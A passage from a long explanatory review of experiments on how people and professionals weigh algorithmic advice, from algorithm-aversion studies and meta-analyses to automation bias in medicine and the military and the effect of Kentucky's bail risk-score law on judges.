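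Other experiments make participants choose whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's will determine their pay. This is a cruder measure, because someone who would have moved their forecast 45% of the way towards the algorithm's and someone who would have ignored it may both choose their own forecasts.

### Seeing the model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used the choice design. Participants acted as business school admissions officers and used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

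Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then decided whose forecasts would count for the next 10 students, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model forecast better than people did. In the first study it would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. In two other studies, which asked people to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Yet in all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people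 who had not. Seeing the human forecaster make mistakes did not put people off that forecaster in the same way. When the comparison includes only those who saw the model do better, the drop in people choosing the model is clear in three of the four studies and could be due to chance in the other.

Confidence followed the same pattern. In the first study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, and people who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. The two groups' confidence in their own forecasts hardly differed.

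Some of this disappointment was reasonable, because people had expected too much of the model. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed 6. They expected to place 17 right themselves, but people placed about 2. The mistake was to then choose a human forecaster, who was even less accurate. Participants may have justified this choice by believing that people learn better. They rated the model as more consistent in weighing information but thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though the task gave them little chance to do either.

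The paper's title also overstates the reaction. Among people in that study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, and 55% of those who had seen it fail still did.

### The same number under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured weight on advice instead. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and since averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully credit it either to other people or to an algorithm. They repeated the experiment with song charts and with dating, where they expected people to care more about human judgment.

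| Task | Weight when the label was "algorithm" | Weight when the label was other people |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how a stranger would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The "algorithm" label also made people more confident. In the weight task, confidence rose from about 71 to 80 out of 100 after advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and from 71 to 75 after the same advice labelled as coming from people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result. On average, they expected advice labelled as human to have 14 points more influence, but it had about 12 points less.

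This comes close to showing that a number gains authority from its source alone, but a label does carry some information. People know that an algorithm has often processed more data than a stranger has, so it can be sensible to trust it more when they know nothing else. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment in which 671 participants knew how each piece of advice had been produced. The human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, and the algorithm's was based on guesses from 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, when the best weights were about 0.5 and 1. They relied more on the algorithm but fell much further short of the best weight for it. So Logg's finding is compatible with Grove and Meehl's complaint that people neglect good formulas.

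The advice in these tasks was a real average of many guesses, so the experiments show little about whether people would follow bad advice as readily.

### Why the two results can both be true

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues (most experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Chose one source for every forecast | Revised their own estimate |
| Alternative to the algorithm | Usually their own judgement | Advice from other people |
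| What they knew about past errors | Some groups saw the results | Nobody saw any results |
| Quality of the two sources | The model was more accurate | The advice was identical |

Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without showing participants any results, to see how much the alternative to the model mattered. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when it was their own. People were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's, so what looks like a dislike of algorithms is probably partly confidence in their own judgment.

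They also pointed out that the people in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Later writers had cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but the paper contains no such claim. The two teams therefore agree about people who have not seen an algorithm fail. How often people see such failures in real life remains in dispute.

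Officials who use risk scores rarely see past scores set beside outcomes, so they are mostly in the same position as Logg's participants. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. If so, a court or welfare office may keep trusting a poor score because it does not see the mistakes, while a sales department that learns every week how wrong its forecasts were might abandon a good forecasting algorithm.

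### A little control, and other remedies

Dietvorst and his two colleagues next looked for a way to keep people using a model they knew was imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants predicted how real high school students had scored on a maths test. They learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could adjust the forecasts if they chose to use the model.

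When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. A later study tested tighter limits. In that study, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Two percentiles is small next to the average error of 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the model with that limit as with a limit of 10, and on average they used only about two-thirds of the adjustment allowed.

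People who could adjust the model by a limited amount forecast better than people who could not change it, because more of them used it. In the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could change 10 of the model's forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than people who could change nothing, but their forecasts were no more accurate. That fits the finding that staff who changed offenders' computed risk levels by hand made the predictions worse.

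These experiments suggest that giving people the power to overrule a score can make them more willing to use it, even when the power is too small to correct anything important. Institutions often describe that power as a check on the machine. In a final study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with it, more tolerant of its errors and more likely to think it superior. This is useful when the model is good, but the effect does not depend on the model's quality, so staff might accept a bad score just as readily if they can adjust it slightly.

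Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The overall effect was small, a gap between groups of 0.23 times the usual spread between individuals. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. Their recommendations include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

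*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five studies with 1,167 participants in which people used an algorithm more when it was labeled as "learning". Dietvorst's participants believed that machines do not learn from mistakes, and the label directly addresses that belief.

These remedies are meant for algorithms that are worth using, but none of them depends on the algorithm being accurate. For example, an employer who tells new staff that the whole office relies on a tool is using one of them.

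### Pooling the results

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine whether people prefer algorithms or humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people leaned towards AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they leaned towards humans by 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI would beat a random rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second.

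MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes studies covering 93 kinds of decision. It reports that people favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large sets of data, and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes the resistance to people's wish for someone to recognise what is unusual about them.

This theory accounts for both starting points fairly well, since Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in the model's ability and Logg's had no reason to doubt it. But according to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each situation for capability and personal treatment, rather than the participants themselves. Coders know roughly what the public thinks of robot therapists, so their ratings may partly restate the preferences the theory is supposed to explain.

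The theory's conditions depend on what people perceive, which matters for institutions because a score can meet the first condition through a good reputation. People can also disagree about whether a score meets the second. A caseworker with 200 files may see a risk score as a way of sorting them, while each of the 200 families sees it as a decision about themselves. The review also found that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did, which is a reason to be careful about inferring behavior from surveys.

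*Not all AI is created equal*, the other review, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (0.21). *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output they posted online, breaks this down. Negative figures in the table mean people preferred the human.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Studies from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
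| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 |
| Human alternative was an expert | −0.27 |
| Human alternative was not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI acted with extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI had limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performed as well as the human | −0.23 |
| AI performed better than the human | −0.11 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 |
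| Law and public safety | −0.45 |

Aversion nearly disappears when the AI is compared with an ordinary person, as in most of Logg's experiments. It also nearly disappears when the AI has limited autonomy, which agrees with the experiments on adjustment. The rows on performance suggest that accuracy matters. People liked the AI much less when it did worse than the human, and when it did better, their aversion was too small to distinguish from zero. But well over half of the effects came from studies that didn't tell people how the AI's performance compared with the human's, and an official using a purchased score often doesn't know this either.

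The gap has narrowed most over time in people's judgements of competence, where it is zero after 2020. In measures of behaviour it has shrunk less, from −0.32 to −0.19. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, says that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The data can hardly show that, because the newest study in the pool dates from 2023 and most of the data describe opinion about older kinds of software.

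The effects behind the average of −0.21 also vary widely. By the team's own estimate, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20, a strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for machines. The average is therefore of little help in predicting what will happen in a particular office. The two reviews disagree even about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people liked physical robots more than invisible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people disliked robots most of all, though only 13 of their 440 effects involved robots. Much seems to depend on which studies a team collects and how it sorts them.

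### Checking the machine's work

In all the experiments described so far, participants had to predict something they could not look up. Many office workers now instead check an AI's answers against a document and correct any errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this kind of checking with 2,784 people in the United States. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence on AI risks, also describes the study.

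Each participant saw 10 tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to judge whether the statement was correct. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect greenhouse gas emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the statements without using AI and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. When a statement was wrong, half of the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the rest also had to find and enter the right figure.

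People who had to type a correction marked fewer statements as wrong, and so let more errors through. The effect was small, and Beck and colleagues call it a weak tendency. Overall accuracy did not fall, because people also "corrected" fewer figures that were right. Participants judged 68% of the statements correctly when they had to type a correction and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappears after adjusting for participants' characteristics and how long they took. The requirement would still be a bad idea in a job where missing an error does much more harm than querying a correct figure.

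The kind of error mattered much more than the effort. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them meant applying the rules for what counts as an emission. They also rejected one correct statement 79% of the time, because it looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. People compared the figure with the table and believed what they could see, which does not look like deference to a machine. They mostly missed the AI's mistakes when checking required knowledge they lacked.

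The researchers expected first impressions to matter, so they made the first three statements all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half. This made no difference to results on the next seven. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every forecast, but the participants in this experiment had to notice the errors themselves, so some may never have learned that the AI had started badly. A bonus for the most accurate tenth did not help either. People who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than people who liked it, but fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

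Language models also give advice in sentences, which can express doubt in a way that a bare percentage or a "high risk" label does not. That wording can change how people treat the advice. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the search engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers.

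### What participants do not have at stake

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were free to ignore the machine. Of the 440 effects Zehnle and colleagues pooled, 67 measured behaviour and 21 came from outside the laboratory. Participants have no superior and no rule telling them to follow the score, and a wrong decision can't damage their careers. A participant who trusts her own guess too much loses about a dollar, while the caseworker in the earlier example about blame risks her job if she overrules a score.

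Preferring a source is different from obeying it. Officials may follow a risk score they think is worthless because their manager counts how often they depart from it, or ignore one they admire because their colleagues would laugh at them. People dislike AI more in law and social welfare, where agencies have long used scores, than in business management. Defendants and claimants who feel this way do not get to choose who assesses them.

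The artificial setting helps to separate belief in a number's accuracy from other reasons for using it. If officials used numbers only to impress an audience or to protect themselves, people should give them little weight when nobody is watching and they are paid only for the right answer. Logg's participants answered alone and had nobody to blame, yet they still moved further towards a number when they believed an algorithm had produced it. Some of the authority of machine numbers must therefore come from an honest belief that they are likely to be right, as Meehl's side of the argument would predict. Institutions add rules and fear of blame, and the experiments cannot show how much those contribute.

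Most participants in these experiments were amateurs who spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar task. Officials who use the same score for years may learn where it fails, or come to think they need no help. Logg and colleagues found signs of the latter in a small sample of national security staff, who gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people.

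## Experiments with officials, officers and other professionals

Intelligence agencies have long worried that officials will take a number too seriously. In 2007 a US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq avoided precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Analysts write "likely" or "very unlikely" instead. If the agencies are right, professionals give a number some weight just because it is a number, whoever or whatever produced it.

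### "Likely" or 65%

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them US officers of about colonel's rank. In one scenario, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers in a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. All participants then rated their support for a raid and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

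Numbers made these officials more cautious about the raid. At one college, average support for the raid was 4.5 among those who read numbers and 5.3 among those who read words, while average support for waiting was 4.1 with numbers and 3.1 with words. At the other college, support for the raid was 0.9 points lower with numbers. Officials there also judged a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, and some read more hopeful or gloomier versions of each story. Across all the scenarios and versions, numbers made no clear difference to these officials' judgments. Among 1,458 members of the public, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points overall.

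The experiment does not explain the caution, but one possible reason is that readers can multiply numerical probabilities. The chance that the hostages are in the compound and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, and in the scenario the captors would almost certainly kill them if the raid failed. Readers given only "likely" and "very likely" might not realize that the combined chance is about half.

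The agencies' worry therefore gets little support. But the scenario also told participants that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information, and the "high risk" label on a judge's screen usually appears without such a caveat.

### When officials supply the numbers

Numbers did more harm when officials had to produce them. Friedman and colleagues asked participants how likely 35 statements were to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Giving 90% to a true statement scores 0.01, giving 90% to a false one scores 0.81, and answering 50% always scores 0.25.

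Officials who answered in percentages scored 14% worse than those who used phrases, because their answers were more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50% compared with 19 for the phrases. The gap came mostly from the weakest forecasters, and in the better half of the group it was too small to distinguish from chance. It also depends on how the phrases are converted into numbers, and two other methods gave a gap of 6% and 8%.

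Officials were overconfident whether they used percentages or phrases. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials of NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. When they were completely sure, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of those who answered in percentages would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

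The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions of this kind the average total was 110%. A fraud team might therefore get a higher estimate of the chance that a claim is false if it asks how likely the claim is to be false than if it asks how likely it is to be genuine.

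Brief feedback improved officials' scores, where lower is better. Those who spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not. Both averages are still worse than 0.25.

These were quick surveys, and officials take more care over real reports. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The forecasts were too cautious overall, perhaps because review by their office restrained the analysts. But many decisions get no such review, and for those the evidence favours Meehl's side of the argument. An institution that prefers a tested formula to an official's unaided estimate of "90%" may be making a good choice.

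### Admitting doubt

If people trusted a number because it looked exact, publishing a margin of error should reduce their trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They gave people short news texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change, some of which expressed uncertainty in words or as a range. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and vague words lowered it somewhat more. People's prior beliefs affected how much they trusted the figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

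Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, studied 10,519 people's responses to statistics about COVID-19. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the source.

Both teams studied the public, and trusting a figure in a news story is different from acting on one at work. Still, the results weaken one excuse for leaving the margin of error off a risk score, that nobody would believe the score if it were included.

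### Forecasters who discounted the algorithm

The national security staff in Logg's research made forecasts regularly, according to NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk she gave. Logg and colleagues report that these staff relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

An invented example shows how experts can lose to amateurs in this way. Suppose an expert's typical error is 20, an amateur's is 24 and the algorithm's is 10, and that the errors are unrelated. If a person moves a share w of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, the typical error of the final answer is:

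√((1 − w)² × own error² + w² × algorithm's error²)

An expert who moves a fifth of the way has an error of about 16, compared with 13 for an amateur who moves halfway. The expert would have done best by moving 80% of the way, for an error of about 9.

Friedman's results suggest why these people discounted human advice as well, though one small sample can't establish how professionals in general behave. People who feel 90% sure when they should feel 57% sure will see little need for help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they also gave the predictions too little weight.

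### Friend or enemy

An experiment can test whether people resist bad advice, rather than whether they discount good advice, only if some of the advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave such a test to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. After answering, they usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could then keep or change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training,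 and whether its advice was right.

Participants who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of those with moderate knowledge and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is a reasonable guess, but some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the result for the most knowledgeable group probably comes from few people. Participants changed their answers most often after advice from a well-tested human analyst, and preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in training.

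For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Their error analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Young public |
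|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to be misled. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training, which includes the use of AI, may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. The practice scores point to a simpler explanation. The civilians did little better than the 50% they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The gap remains in the third row's estimate, which adjusts for practice scores and other factors, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

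The last row seems to show the opposite problem, that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This is probably a result of how the paper counted rejections. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round had AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have included it. The paper counts 1,592, so it appears to include every round with advice, even those where the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The advice was correct in roughly half of these, or about 800 rounds, and the paper records 718 of them as rejections. Young people with no stake in the matter are unlikely to have rejected nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, many of them already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, and the paper counted that as rejecting its advice.

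The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. Neither detail had much effect on the young civilians. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but the survey picked right and wrong advice at random whatever it said about testing. An officer who receives a real targeting system has to rely on similar assurances from the people who bought it.

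The comparison has other weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets answered in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were in an introductory course and had not yet commanded anyone, and no superior was waiting for their answers. The survey also tested only whether people follow a wrong suggestion, not whether they miss an enemy that the system fails to flag. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, in which case well-trained officers would make the same mistakes as gullible ones.

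### Advice that suits the reader

People may also accept a score because it agrees with what they already think of someone. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants made a decision about school staff after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

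In a study of 605 people and another of 904, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than an expert's. In the larger study, they were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the person's ethnic group, and this applied equally to the algorithm's and the expert's predictions. The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who were also no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, but showed no sign of favoring predictions that matched stereotypes.

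The finding about stereotypes is often repeated as one about officials, but it comes from the study of other participants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were cautious because a national scandal had just broken over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had discriminated against families. That may be right, but they had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. The officials may never have used scores selectively, or they may have known which answer would look bad. The experiments do suggest that a prejudiced reader can use a score selectively however the designers arrived at it, and an audit of the score alone would not detect this.

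### Pathologists against the clock

Military targeting and medical diagnosis often leave little time to check a machine's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied time pressure with 28 pathology staff, 25 of them fully qualified pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The estimate matters because genetic tests on a sample work only if it contains enough tumour DNA, and one common method needs about 25%.

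Each participant estimated all the images unaided, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The team had trained the AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
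| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average movement towards the AI's estimate | 48% of the way | 54% of the way |
| Right answers that became wrong on the AI's advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the pathologists more accurate on average, but it did less well on whether a sample was above or below 25%, the threshold for deciding whether to run a test. On that question, participants who sided with the AI changed 29 wrong answers to right ones and 38 right answers to wrong ones. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the estimates made with AI help, in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier studies found in other branches of medicine.

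Time pressure made people rely on the AI slightly more. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 40% would settle on about 30% without a time limit and 31% with one. Overturned answers were no more common under time pressure. The errors in those cases were larger, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be chance. A ten-second countdown in a web browser also does not closely reproduce the pressure of working in a hospital with a backlog.

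The AI may not have caused some of the 38 reversals. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and the same pathologist may well give a different figure two weeks later. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so it can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

Rosbach and colleagues call the movement towards the AI's figure anchoring, the pull that a first piece of information has on a later judgement. But moving about halfway towards an adviser roughly as good as you is sensible, as the advice experiments with lay people assumed. The participants still moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, but they moved less, which suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad. Having over 15 years in the job, rather than under 5, was associated with moving about 18 percentage points less of the way towards the AI's figure.

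### When experts do give way

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign breast X-rays to standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

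The cadets' 8.3% is a better comparison for these figures, because it also counts only cases where the advice was wrong. The pathologists' 7% would be misleading, because it is a share of all estimates made with AI help, including the many where the AI was right. Radiologists know far more about mammograms than cadets know about aircraft, so lack of training can't explain why the radiologists followed wrong advice more often.

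The tasks differed in how easily people could prove the machine wrong. A cadet could compare the wing tips with a guide, but a radiologist choosing between neighbouring categories has no such guide, and the AI's choice may look defensible. This agrees with the experiment on checking company reports, in which people caught misread digits but missed errors that could only be spotted by applying specialist rules.

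The order of events may matter too. The cadets had given an answer seconds before the advice arrived, so following it meant admitting a mistake. The radiologists saw the suggestion while they were deciding. No experiment here varied only the order, so this remains a guess, but an institution could test it at little expense. In most offices, people see the machine's output while they are deciding, as Kentucky's bail judges did.

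## Natural experiments in courts and immigration detention

Unlike participants in most experiments, judges and immigration officers have careers at stake, and their decisions leave records. Those records alone can't show whether an official followed a score or would have made the same decision without it. Telling the two apart requires a change in the score or its advice that is unrelated to the person being judged, as when a law attaches new advice to an existing score or a clerk copies the wrong figure onto a form. Economists have found such changes in American courts and immigration detention. Their studies are the most direct evidence on whether an official number influences decisions beyond the information it carries.

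### Advice added to an old score

On Kentucky's bail checklist, a total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer phoned the result to a judge within 24 hours of booking. The state used the same questions and bands from March 2011 to the end of June 2013.

On 8 June 2011 a new law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, so judges were advised to release a defendant with 13 points but received no advice about one with 14. The state still calculated risk exactly as before.

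The cut-off was a political choice. About 90% of defendants scored below 14, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature set the cut-off higher because it wanted more leniency, and it could have used the same scores to recommend less leniency.

Albright sets out two theories of what such advice does. In the first, a recommendation matters only because it tells the judge something about the defendant's risk. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level, so the law should have changed nothing. In the second, the recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Let m be the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and B the blame the judge then suffers. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant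 in jail, and J the cost to the judge of jailing him. The judge sets money bail when:

m × B > d × J

Suppose, using invented figures, that m is 12%, B is 100, d is 50% and J is 16. The judge's expected loss is 12 from leniency and 8 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can say afterwards that the legislature advised release, B might fall to 60. The expected loss from leniency is then 7.2, so the judge releases the man, although nobody has learned anything new about him.

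### What the judges did

Albright tested the theories on about 131,000 first bail decisions. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. This would have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright left those offences out.

The broader comparison is between defendants whose cases came with the new advice and high-risk defendants whose cases did not. Before the law, judges released 31% of the first group without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

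The narrower comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. Even before the law, judges treated the two groups differently, because they heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and because more of the people just above the line had felony convictions. The gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 after it. Since the earlier reasons for the gap had not changed, Albright attributes the extra 6.2 percentage points to the advice. That is a relative increase of about 40%, since 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail.

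The experiment is slightly confounded because the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been hearing it by comparing people on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same. A label of "low" instead of "moderate" raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the label reacted to it equally in both periods, they had heard it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an estimated effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the advice alone, an increase of 30 to 40% for people near the line where the advice differs.

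Albright also checked people with no points who were charged with misdemeanours. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such people are low risk. Before the law, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points.

The weakest part of the evidence is the estimate of the earlier gap, which is noisy because the records from before the law cover less than three months. The conclusion that the advice mattered doesn't depend on that estimate alone, because the broader comparison and the check on obvious cases also support it. So does the 9.9-point jump at the lower cutoff, which comes from the label alone, much as the letter grades in Vietnam changed where bombs fell.

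### Was it cover?

These results are strong evidence against the theory that a recommendation only informs the judge. Albright thinks they fit the theory that it protects the judge from blame. If so, they are the best measurement so far of the reputational protection that Hood's account of blame predicts. Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

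The evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. New York judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, and critics complained that the bail did not fit his risk assessment. Albright's data record what Kentucky's judges decided, and their motive is inferred from the pattern.

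Other motives would produce the same pattern. A judge may think that elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how lenient the state should be, and follow their advice out of respect for the law. Judges could also follow the advice to save effort, since overruling it meant saying a few extra words in a call that lasts only a few minutes. Both explanations, like the desire for cover from blame, predict a rise for low- and moderate-risk defendants and none for the rest. Researchers could test for fear of blame by comparing judges who are about to face voters with judges who have just won an election, since only that motive should change with the time left until the next election.

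On any of these interpretations, the pressure on judges came from the legislature. The checklist determined whom the advice covered, but judges had been free to ignore its results for years.

### How the effect faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, had studied the same law earlier in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. She found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released from jail. Both can be true because waiving money bail for someone who would have paid it doesn't change whether that person is released. Missed court dates and crimes committed before trial also increased.

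According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail rose by 13 points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the magazine.

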